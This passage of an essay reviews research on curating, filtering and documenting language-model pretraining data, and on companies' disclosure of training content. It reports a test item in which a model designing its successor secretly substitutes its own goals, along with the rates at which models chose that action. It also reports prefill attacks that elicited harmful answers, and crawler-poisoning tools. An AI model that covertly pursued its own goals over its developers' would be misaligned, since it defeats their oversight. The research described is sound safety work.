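The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version received the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They compared several treatments, including an instruction to be respectful, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and steering. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.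 Steering shifts the network's activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on *RealToxicityPrompts* and on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
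| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic with any of the treatments. Its advantage was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after DPO. Stronger steering lowered toxicity further but made the writing worse, so a fair comparison should hold that damage equal. At nearly the same loss (2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model's toxicity score on ToxiGen was 8, against 20 for the clean model, but on *RealToxicityPrompts* the scores were 14 and 13. Another test used 200 prompts optimised to elicit harmful text. With strong steering, 77 succeeded against the 4chan model and 92 against the clean model, a difference small enough to be chance.

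I would be cautious about generalising from 4chan.

All the toxic text came from one forum with a recognisable style, and that style may be easier to suppress than abuse scattered through novels and news comments. The treatments are also applied to a more toxic base model, which becomes a problem if later training weakens their effect.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that further training can easily undo a model's refusals. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all similar tuning, including examples of refusals, after which every model refused almost all harmful requests. They then trained the models a little further on school maths problems. After this, the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and a model pretrained only on pages that a classifier had rated completely safe complied with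 43.8%.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their comparison comes close to testing Goldberg's and Buckman's intuition directly, and supports it by only five percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues tested a filtered model from the same study. It was much more likely than the unfiltered one to comply with a harmful request when the prompt contained examples of compliance with other harmful requests, but it was slightly more resistant to further training on harmful answers.

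### Adding text instead of removing it

Maini and colleagues got much larger improvements by writing new text. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and a language model rewrote those rated 1 to 3 to explain the harm. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The worst pages became conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then essays about why such requests are wrong.

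Adding the rewritten pages to the safe ones reduced compliance after the maths training to 33.6%. The refusals brought it down to 25.1% and the moral essays to 20.0%. The researchers also scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages in the pretraining text. When answering, the finished model compared several continuations and dropped those most likely to lead to the marker, which reduced compliance to 8.4%. Introducing the marker only during tuning gave about 30%, so the timing made a large difference.

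The refusals are examples of the behaviour the test measures, so these later gains are weak evidence about the effect of harmful text itself. The gains do show that examples can have a longer-lasting effect if the pretraining data includes them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to text about AI. They suspected that a model trained on many accounts of treacherous machines would act treacherously when told it was an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and of villainous fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained other models on extra documents, written by language models, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

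In each test question, the models chose between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action, before and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Change to the pretraining text | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
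| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 15% |

Adding good examples, about 1% of the text, improved behavior far more than filtering did, and most of the improvement remained after tuning. Behavior also improved on questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, where bad choices after tuning fell from 29% to 10%. However, adding the examples lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

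However, the added documents closely resembled the test. The effect was much weaker when the researchers added fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The tuning examples also dealt mainly with misuse by people, not with an AI pursuing its own ends, so better-targeted tuning might have closed some of the gap. OLMo 3, a separate model of similar size made without this technique, chose the bad action 15% of the time. Its makers used different pretraining text and more tuning, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests there are other ways to reach a similar score.

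Bad examples spread throughout pretraining made the tuned model behave better than the one with no added documents, but adding them only at the end made it behave worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in tuning, as Li, Chen and colleagues had proposed for toxicity. But Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for why the model with bad examples throughout had already begun to improve late in pretraining, while it was still receiving them.

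Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found that timing mattered. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, they kept the data sources and methods fixed and varied only when the interventions began. Models were often most robust when they first trained on safe text alone for 20% to 60% of pretraining. Starting the interventions immediately worked better when a safety-aware method also selected the model's output words. Neither result supports leaving harmful text wherever it happens to appear in the crawled data.

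### Verdicts inside the training text

A model might also learn to check its own writing. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) call their version Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divided educational web pages into passages of up to about a hundred words. After each passage, a small classifier inserted a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe", with the type of harm if there was one. An unsafe verdict ended the document, so the model learned to stop there. The main model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Its tuning examples contained verdicts in the same format.

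To test whether the verdicts were needed in pretraining, the researchers trained another model that saw them only during tuning. It identified 80% of unsafe answers, compared with 91% for the model trained on verdicts in both stages. Both models kept the behaviour after further training on harmless material. During further training on harmful answers, the model that had learned it only in tuning soon lost it, while the other kept it for longer. The gap in identifying unsafe answers narrowed as the models grew towards 4 billion parameters, so including verdicts in pretraining may matter less for large models.

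This durability depended on the company keeping control of the model, because it had to mix a few of its own examples into any further training and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. After training on harmful answers, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests with these precautions and 79.5% without them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no reason to keep either precaution.

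Li, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where they could control everything a model read. They counted sentences like "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because a patient may need to know what a drug does. They counted it as harmful to name a drug in answer to a question about how to cause heart failure. They removed every sentence that went from a harmful effect to a drug from the pretraining text, then taught a small model to refuse questions about how to cause such effects.

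The model could still work out the answers because it had learned from the harmless examples to reverse facts. When an attacker supplied the first word of its reply, it gave a harmful answer 31% of the time, and 43% after further harmless training. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings led to higher rates, 43% and 62%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

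Adding verdicts to the filtered text reduced harmful answers to 8% under the first attack and 2% after further training, with 75% accuracy on safe questions. This model learned to withhold harmful answers even though its pretraining text contained none. At least in this very simple world, the model didn't need to see harmful answers as long as it had another way to learn what to avoid.

### Curation by language model

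Adding and rewriting text puts the data first and has developers decide what goes into a corpus, as Bender and her co-authors wanted. But their 2021 proposal also called for a corpus small enough for people to document, and this approach doesn't provide one. Tice and colleagues added their good examples to 550 billion tokens of mostly unexamined web text, and they consider it an advantage that developers can add such examples without filtering.

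The new text is also far too long for anyone to check by reading. Maini and colleagues generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages, or roughly 75 billion words. One person would need 2,500 years to read them at the speed used earlier for GPT-3's corpus. The developers do know which model wrote each page and what instructions it had, which is more than anyone knows about most web pages. They also propose a "data safety report card" that shows how much harmful material a dataset contains, but not whose writing is in it.

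Rewriting also does not add accounts from people the crawler missed. A curator following the 2021 proposal might have looked for Black Duluth residents' accounts of the lynchings there. The rewritten page has an invented parent, and the part of the conversation printed in *Safety Pretraining* mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. If the classifier mistakes a harmless post in African American English for abuse, the rewriting model may turn it into a lesson about abuse. The writer's words would then be missing from the corpus, as they would be if a filter had deleted the post.

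### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering out toxic text seems to give tuned models little protection, while the effects of the *Deep Ignorance* filter for dangerous biology lasted through thousands of steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as insulting people or trying to comply with harmful requests. It requires no precise information, so a model can develop it from many kinds of text. Knowledge of a laboratory technique, however, is precise and comes from few documents. They propose that exposing a model to bad examples can help developers control its propensities, while filtering works for knowledge.

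A model trained only on polite text could plausibly still put together an insult from words like "your", "cooking" and "terrible", but it can't work out the melting point of an obscure compound by combining words it has seen.

O'Brien and colleagues' tests on the filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* support the part about propensities. Their attempt to suppress knowledge by adding text supports the other part. They rewrote biology papers with wrong technical details and mixed them into the last stage of pretraining, hoping to confuse the model about dangerous subjects. This did little to improve on filtering, and the model's scores went up on several tests. Added documents had changed how Tice and colleagues' models behaved, but here they didn't reliably make a model more ignorant. Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment also fits, since removing medical text made it easier to teach a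 model to refuse medical questions.

Some results fit the hypothesis less well. Tice and colleagues used filtering to reduce a propensity from 45% to 31% before tuning. After tuning, the difference was only four points, but it grew to ten when the prompt identified the models as AI assistants. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text also makes base models less toxic. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as a claim about what survives tuning and attack than as a claim that removal can't affect propensities.

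In the artificial world of drugs, the harmful answers were precise facts, but the model recovered many of them by reversing facts that the filter had left in.

The hypothesis also combines two explanations, precision and rarity. Dangerous biology is both precise and rare in a web corpus, while rudeness is vague and common. If a filter misses 5% of the relevant documents, a subject covered in 400 documents is left with 20, and one covered in 400,000 is left with 20,000. Toxicity may persist after filtering simply because so much of it gets through. The studies also differ in model size, training text and tests, so comparing them can't separate the effects of precision and rarity.

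An experiment could test how filtering the training data affects later tuning. Researchers would invent two sets of facts, such as the properties of imaginary chemicals, and two habits, such as belittling people from an imaginary town. They would put one set of facts and one habit into a few hundred documents each, and the other set and habit into several hundred thousand each. One model would train on the whole corpus. Four others would each train on a copy with 95% of the documents about a different one of the four items filtered out. Researchers would then tune all five models to withhold the facts and avoid the habits, and finally retrain them to bring the facts and habits back.

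If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should make both sets of facts slow to return but give little protection against either habit. Tuning might even control the habits better in the model that had seen all the examples. If the effect of filtering depends on rarity instead, it should work on the rare facts and the rare habit but fail on the common ones.

Pretraining each model takes 12 hours on 16 processors at the scale Li, Chen and colleagues used. At the price Tice and colleagues assume, $1.75 per processor-hour, pretraining all five models twice would cost about $3,400. Repeating the experiment with larger models would cost much more, but it would be worth doing because larger models learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

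## Can the training data of a capable model be documented?

In 2021, Bender and colleagues proposed that datasets be no larger than their developers could document. Research on filtering mostly leaves this part of the proposal aside, because filtering only requires identifying the documents to remove. GPT-3's corpus contained about 500 billion tokens. In 2026 Marin, a project that builds language models in public, started preparing its latest large training run with 25.25 trillion tokens, about fifty times as many. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person working full time about 570,000 years and cost about $22 billion in wages.

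Anyone who documents a corpus of this size has to do it without reading most of it. Whether the documentation would satisfy the critics depends on what it lets people do. For example, someone whose phone number a model prints might want to know where it came from and have it removed.

### Why developers kept collecting text

Language models had improved steadily as developers added parameters and text, so developers with more computing power wanted more text to train on. Held (2026) writes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that recent open-weight models are trained on between 15 and 40 trillion tokens. Held adds that even fairly low-quality documents are useful, since much of what a model will encounter is messy.

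Better selection could in principle have made smaller datasets good enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the developer Reflection's open-weight model Beam, gives unusually detailed figures on selection. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. It then set aside the pages on mathematics, code and science, and the rest of the English text shrank as follows.

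| Stage | English web text left, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Before further filtering | 100.8 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 47.0 |
| After rules for obvious junk | 14.9 |
| After a quality classifier | 6.7 |

Reflection kept about one token in fifteen, but the remaining 6.7 trillion tokens are about thirteen times GPT-3's whole corpus. Beam also trained on code, scientific documents and text in other languages.

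Reflection tested changes to the data by training a series of models of increasing size. It first fitted a curve to the old recipe, $L = aC^b + c$, which gives the loss $L$ after an amount of computing $C$. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from the fit, and $b$ is negative because more computing lowers the loss. If a new recipe reaches the loss $L$ with computing $C$, its compute efficiency is

$$\text{CE}=\frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

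This value is the computing the old recipe would have needed to reach the same result, divided by the computing the new one used. Sorting English web pages with Reflection's own quality classifier instead of a widely used open one gave a value of 1.35 on general web text, so training on pages sorted with the open classifier would have needed 35% more computing.

Another of Reflection's experiments suggests why better sorting by quality hasn't led to small datasets. Reflection divided the English pages into twenty quality tiers and trained models on only the best few, repeating pages to keep the total number of tokens the same. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. Reflection kept the top nine for Beam because it would be much larger than any of these models. Presumably, a model on a long training run learns most of what it can from the best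 pages in a few passes, after which a new mediocre page helps more than another repetition. If so, training on a small corpus sacrifices more ability in a larger model.

### A thousand people and 1.6 terabytes

BigScience, a one-year collaboration that began in May 2021 and involved more than a thousand people, has come closest to carrying out the critics' proposal at scale. Its members wanted to train a model comparable in size to GPT-3, but on multilingual text that was better documented and more representative. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset they built for this model, BLOOM. The dataset has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

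Two of the four authors listed on the published *Stochastic Parrots* paper worked on ROOTS. Angelina McMillan-Major led the paper on the ROOTS catalogue of sources and collected word lists for the dataset's filters. Margaret Mitchell, listed on the 2021 paper as "Shmitchell", helped lead the removal of personal information. Bender and Gebru did not co-author the ROOTS paper, but Anna Rogers, who had answered the objections to curation, did.

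BigScience began by asking people which sources were worth including, through hackathons with local groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Participants entered sources in languages they knew and filled in a record for each, producing a catalogue of 252 sources. They also proposed 456 websites to widen the range of countries covered, and BigScience took these sites' pages from Common Crawl's archive. After adding code and other collections and cleaning everything, BigScience had 485 datasets, which make up 62% of ROOTS. Documents include enough information to trace them to their sources.

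The other 38% comes from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web text based on a single crawl from February 2021. Laurençon and colleagues explain that earlier models had relied on such text, so leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. BigScience was also about a third short of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing time. A project founded on deliberate selection thus added a crawl, partly to reach the right size, and Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicted with its values of consent and privacy.

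Speakers of 13 languages chose the settings for filtering OSCAR. For the blocklists, BigScience asked them to choose words that indicate pornographic spam, not words about sexuality in general, and to let some spam through rather than remove harmless pages. C4's blocklist did the opposite, and Dodge and colleagues found that it removed gay and lesbian writing. The OSCAR filters removed 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones. The percentages alone don't show whether the Bengali pages were worse or the settings stricter, but someone who reads Bengali chose those settings, and anyone can look them up.

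Good records also expose mistakes. The paper reports, for example, that a bug led BigScience to keep only GitHub code under one family of licences. The records also show how unevenly the corpus represents people. English makes up 30% of it, while all the sub-Saharan African languages together have 0.4 gigabytes, about one part in 4,000. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, only slightly more than the eighty answers in PALMS. Laurençon and colleagues write that their reliance on medium and large digital sources "still over-represents privileged voices and language varieties". Most people missing from a web crawl will also be missing from digital libraries, unless someone records them.

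### Licences instead of communities

Later projects documented their right to use the text they collected. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. It comes from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, research papers and transcripts of recordings. With only 30 sources, the makers could describe each one.

Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the collection performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text. The comparison is fair to the data because the models were trained with similar amounts of computing, but Llama 2 was almost two years old by then. The collection's eight terabytes also come to only about 2 trillion tokens, while Held gives 15 to 40 trillion for recent models.

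A licence shows that the copyright holder agreed to reuse, or that nobody holds the copyright any more, but not that the people described in a document agreed to anything. For example, a court record can be in the public domain and still contain a private person's phone number.

Developers have a practical reason to care about licences, however, because publishing a dataset exposes it to legal action. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes another large open collection, lists datasets that disappeared after takedown requests or legal challenges. One was MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, which was removed from the dataset site Hugging Face after a copyright notice. Experiments that depended on these datasets could no longer be repeated, and much of the loss fell on independent researchers and small organisations. Site owners are also withdrawing permission. Researchers found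 that 5% of the tokens in C4 had come under new restrictions in one year.

### Respecting a refusal after the fact

Site owners usually refuse permission through a robots.txt file, which specifies the pages crawlers may collect. Developers who respect these files generally follow the version in force on the day of the crawl. A dataset can therefore still include pages from a site that blocks AI crawlers today, if they were copied years earlier.

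Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, corrected this for a family of open models made by Swiss public institutions. They fetched the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that supplied the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its blocked pages from every crawl back to 2013. If they couldn't find a site's file, they kept its text. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others, much less than most quality filters remove.

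The corpus contains 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the scripts that rebuild it and the toxicity classifiers they used for nine languages. In each of these languages, they removed the 5% of web documents with the highest toxicity scores. Because the filter is public, outsiders can check whether it affects some groups more than others. The fixed percentage is questionable because a language with mostly harmless web pages loses the same share of them as a language with many abusive ones.

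Apertus offers mixed protection to a person whose phone number a model prints. Only whoever runs a website can opt it out, so the people who write on the site or appear in it have no say. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, but no other personal details, whereas ROOTS had redacted phone numbers too.

They also changed the training itself to stop the model from reciting documents. A method called the Goldfish objective leaves a small set $M$ of token positions out of the loss:

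$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i\notin M}\log f_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The model still receives the omitted tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, and the same tokens are omitted each time a passage recurs. If the model starts to reproduce the passage, its output therefore tends to diverge at an omitted token. This largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. It probably protects phone numbers less well, because Apertus omitted about 2% of tokens, and a number only a few tokens long will usually contain none of them.

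Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests and beat some open-weight models that don't disclose their data. But Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports that some users called it "unusable" within weeks of its release. Its developers have since trained it on another 2 to 4 trillion tokens, depending on the model's size, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* confirms that the data remain open. Ibrahim finds version 1.5 closer to its rivals but still weak on key tasks. It isn't clear how much of this weakness comes from the restrictions on data, since its rivals also differ in computing power, tuning and staff.

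### A catalogue of 25 trillion tokens

Marin documents a much larger collection with far fewer people by assembling datasets that others have made. Its catalogue lists 152 datasets and records where Marin obtained each one and, where possible, the exact version. Most of the text comes from a few large suppliers, including the chip company NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the open OLMo models.

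The project's software, Datakit, puts all the documents into one format and removes duplicates across the whole collection. This step removed 2.33 billion of the 18.71 billion documents, or 2.13 trillion tokens. Datakit then deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with the tests Marin uses to evaluate its models, which removed another 13.7 billion tokens and left about 23.1 trillion.

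Marin removed only about 8% of its tokens, whereas Reflection discarded more than 90% of its English web text. This is mostly because Marin's suppliers had already filtered their crawls, and Marin's counts don't include what they removed. Someone who wants to know whether Marin's corpus lost gay or African American writing has to check each supplier's documentation. Suppliers' labels can also be wrong. Held warns that a file marked as training data may contain the answers to a public test.

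Marin's public register gives each dataset's size and general category, and whether it is synthetic or machine-translated. It also has a licence column, but this is blank for the English part of Common Corpus, which contains about a trillion tokens.

Marin doesn't host copies of the datasets. Datakit downloads each one from its original publisher, so if a publisher removes a document, later Marin runs won't include it. The publisher of one of its largest code collections regularly removes the work of programmers who opt out. This gives people more recourse than most developers offer, but it also prevents anyone from rebuilding exactly the same corpus later. Held accepts this limitation. A permanent public archive would make research easier to repeat, but it would also preserve the phone number.

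The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi has gone further and published the training text itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models and releases 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code that produced it, and hundreds of snapshots of the models saved during training. Four of the models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and the largest, with 375 billion parameters, was trained on 15.1 trillion.

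K2-Horizon is the best evidence so far that a capable model can have public training data. The researchers compared its largest model with four open-weight models from around the same time, and it came first or second on most tests of coding and agentic tasks. It also beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial OpenAI model, on one test of using software tools. It was weaker on expert-level science. No comparison with the strongest commercial models, such as GPT-6 Astra, is available, but a developer evidently doesn't need to keep its training data secret to match other open-weight developers.

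About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic. The researchers published the process that generated them, so the origin of this text is known unusually precisely. They describe this process as the part of a model's development that open releases disclose least often.

### What a catalogue leaves out

These projects all describe their data, but in units of very different size.

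| Collection | Size | Parts described separately | Average size of a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS, without OSCAR | 1 terabyte | 485 | 2 gigabytes |
| The Common Pile | 8 terabytes | 30 | 270 gigabytes |
| Marin | 100 terabytes | 152 | 660 gigabytes |
| K2-Horizon, released data | 21.6 terabytes | 24 | 900 gigabytes |

The averages are rough, since a few giant datasets supply most of Marin's text, and even the community part of ROOTS includes a large Chinese web crawl. But they show how documentation could keep pace with size. The 2021 budget rule assumed that each extra gigabyte takes some work to document. If a developer describes whole sources instead, and each description takes an amount of work $k$, then $S$ sources take $kS$ however much text they contain. Adding another year of Common Crawl to an existing entry takes almost no extra work. The rule then no longer limits the dataset's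 size, and the record becomes vaguer as the dataset grows.

Software can add detail to the documentation of each source. Datakit sorts documents into 200 groups by combining 40 topics with five bands of quality. Text unlike the rest of a corpus takes more tokens per byte to encode, so BigScience measured this rate for each dataset, which helped it find files labelled with the wrong language. Such statistics take little computation per document, and a person could never compile them by reading.

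Quality labels depend on the classifier that assigns them. Reflection tested two widely used open classifiers on a small set of pages that people had chosen as clearly good or bad, including well-written pages about taboo subjects. It measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one, where guessing would give 50%. One scored 65% and the other 52%. Reflection's own classifier scored 91%, but Reflection also decided what counted as good. The test pages were deliberately difficult, but the open classifiers scored only 60% and 66% on ordinary web pages, which a language model had labelled for Reflection. A "high quality" label in a dataset's record therefore means that a particular classifier scored the document highly, and another might not have.

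Developers' checks also affect what they notice. Reflection found that the standard rules for cleaning web text, modelled on those used for Gopher, would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in its finished collections of web pages on mathematics, code and science, so it wrote separate rules for each subject. Lucy and colleagues had found that Gopher's rules filtered other topics unevenly too. Reflection could have tested its filters for losses like these, or for losses by dialect, in much the same way, but it breaks down its figures for web text only by subject and language.

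The reasons for selecting data are even harder to document automatically. Marin decided how often to sample from each of its 200 groups by training more than a thousand small models on different mixtures and fitting a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture. The code is public, so anyone can see how the team arrived at the final proportions. But the corpus has much of one topic and little of another because that mixture was predicted to score well. The choice of tests thus replaces the curator's judgement in the 2021 proposal. This method gives no reason to include a group whose writing doesn't improve the scores, unless somebody adds a test on which it matters.

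BigScience came much closer to what Bender and colleagues had asked for. It wrote down its values before collecting the data and explained which of its decisions conflicted with them. But it needed a thousand people to build a corpus about a sixtieth the size of Marin's starting collection. Nobody has shown that the method could work for 20 trillion tokens, though a developer could apply it to part of a corpus, such as the sources in languages its staff can't read.

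### What companies disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering of their data for safety. Outsiders usually cannot find out how much they remove. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text. The company mentions removing duplicates and using classifiers, and says its crawler follows robots.txt, but the card does not state what the filtering was for.

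The EU's AI Act now requires more than this. Companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission set out the form in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market, as Maynard explains in a blog post on who has complied.

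OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much a company can reveal on the form while keeping its sources private. For the amount of text, OpenAI ticked the highest of three boxes, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion. It also reported more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI's own crawler collected pages from about March 2013 to May 2026.

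The only text dataset that OpenAI names is Common Crawl. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the template requires developers to list the websites that supplied the most data. OpenAI instead lists kinds of website, such as patent archives, government resources and "community and general-interest sites", without naming any. It also used private data from partners, which it describes as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts", a phrase too broad to show what the data contains.

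Other parts of the form are more informative. OpenAI discloses that it trained on some people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of the synthetic data. It honours robots.txt for its own crawler and takes steps to apply such signals to public datasets. It also uses an American government list of piracy sites to decide what to exclude. To remove illegal content, it may use keywords, classifiers and comparisons with known illegal files. The form includes no figures for how much any of these filters removed.

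| Model | Amount of text | Named sources of web text | What the developer reports filtering | Published removal figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given | None | Duplicates, and documents picked out by unspecified classifiers | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Over 10 trillion tokens | Common Crawl | Duplicates, low quality, unsafe or illegal content, personal information, piracy sites | None |
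| Beam | 23.8 trillion tokens, 13.7 trillion of them distinct | Common Crawl, plus unnamed suppliers | Duplicates, low quality, harmful content, personal information | For each stage of filtering web text |
| Apertus | 15 trillion tokens | All | Opt-outs, toxicity, low quality, some personal details | For opt-outs and toxicity |

Yandex, the Russian company behind the assistant Alice, has partly documented its training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) lists the kinds of text used, including legal codes, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks, and charts their proportions. This would help a doctor judge whether the model was trained on anything relevant, but it wouldn't help a textbook author find out whether their book was included.

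*GPAI Training Transparency*, a project by the Dublin research group AIAL, gives each company's European summary two grades. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ on both, and Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F. Anthropic has published a summary for the more recent Claude Opus 5.5, which the group hasn't graded yet. Maynard had earlier criticised Anthropic, Mistral and xAI for offering only a paragraph of prose, which readers couldn't compare with anything. The European form at least lets readers compare companies' summaries, including what they leave blank.

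### Is secrecy justified?

Companies seldom explain publicly why they keep their training data secret, but competition is an obvious motive. The Commission designed its template to protect trade secrets, as ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* points out. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires a public summary of training data. xAI argued in part that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

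Good data are worth money, and Reflection's better classifier saved it the equivalent of a quarter of the computing on general web text. Yet Reflection published a detailed account of how it built the classifier and chose its filters, which a competitor could imitate, and withheld the names of the companies that supplied its crawls. If competition were the main concern, the reverse would have made more sense. Reflection also benefited from other people's openness, since it adapted OLMo 3's method of repeating the better pages.

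Fear of copyright claims explains the pattern better. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention allegations that many open-weight models contain large amounts of illegally copied material. Publishers and authors could use a list of sources to judge whether they have a case. Developers who publish their data now receive the takedown notices, and those who publish nothing are harder to accuse. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to stay silent, but that is a poor reason to let them. Bender and colleagues wanted people to be able to find out who had used their words and to hold someone responsible, and a copyright claim is one way to do that.

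The argument from security is better. Some people deliberately feed bad text to AI crawlers, and they could use a public list of sources to decide where to put it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines several tools that do this. One of them, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages, written by the same kind of word-counting program as the one that imitated the Bible. The researchers searched part of FineWeb, a public corpus made from Common Crawl, for 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had collected, and found one. FineWeb's language filter had correctly rated the nonsense as English, with 98.5% confidence. Another tool serves defective code, and the cleaning process for one well-known code dataset let through 93.6% of it.

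One nonsense page among hundreds of millions does no harm, but a large amount of bad code might. The researchers conclude that developers can't rely on filters that judge text by how it looks, and need to check either whether it is correct or where it came from. Checking where it came from requires the kind of record the critics asked for in 2021. The researchers could find the maze page only because FineWeb is public. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-6 Astra's corpus contains similar pages.

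A company can give people some recourse without publishing its corpus. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model for images and text whose training records all keep information about their origin through filtering and sampling. With such records, a company could search its corpus when someone complains that its model gave out their phone number, tell them which site the number came from, and remove it before the next training run. This would reveal only one source to one person, so neither competition nor security is much of an objection. The finished model would still contain the number, so the company would also have to tune the model or screen its answers to keep it from giving the number out again.
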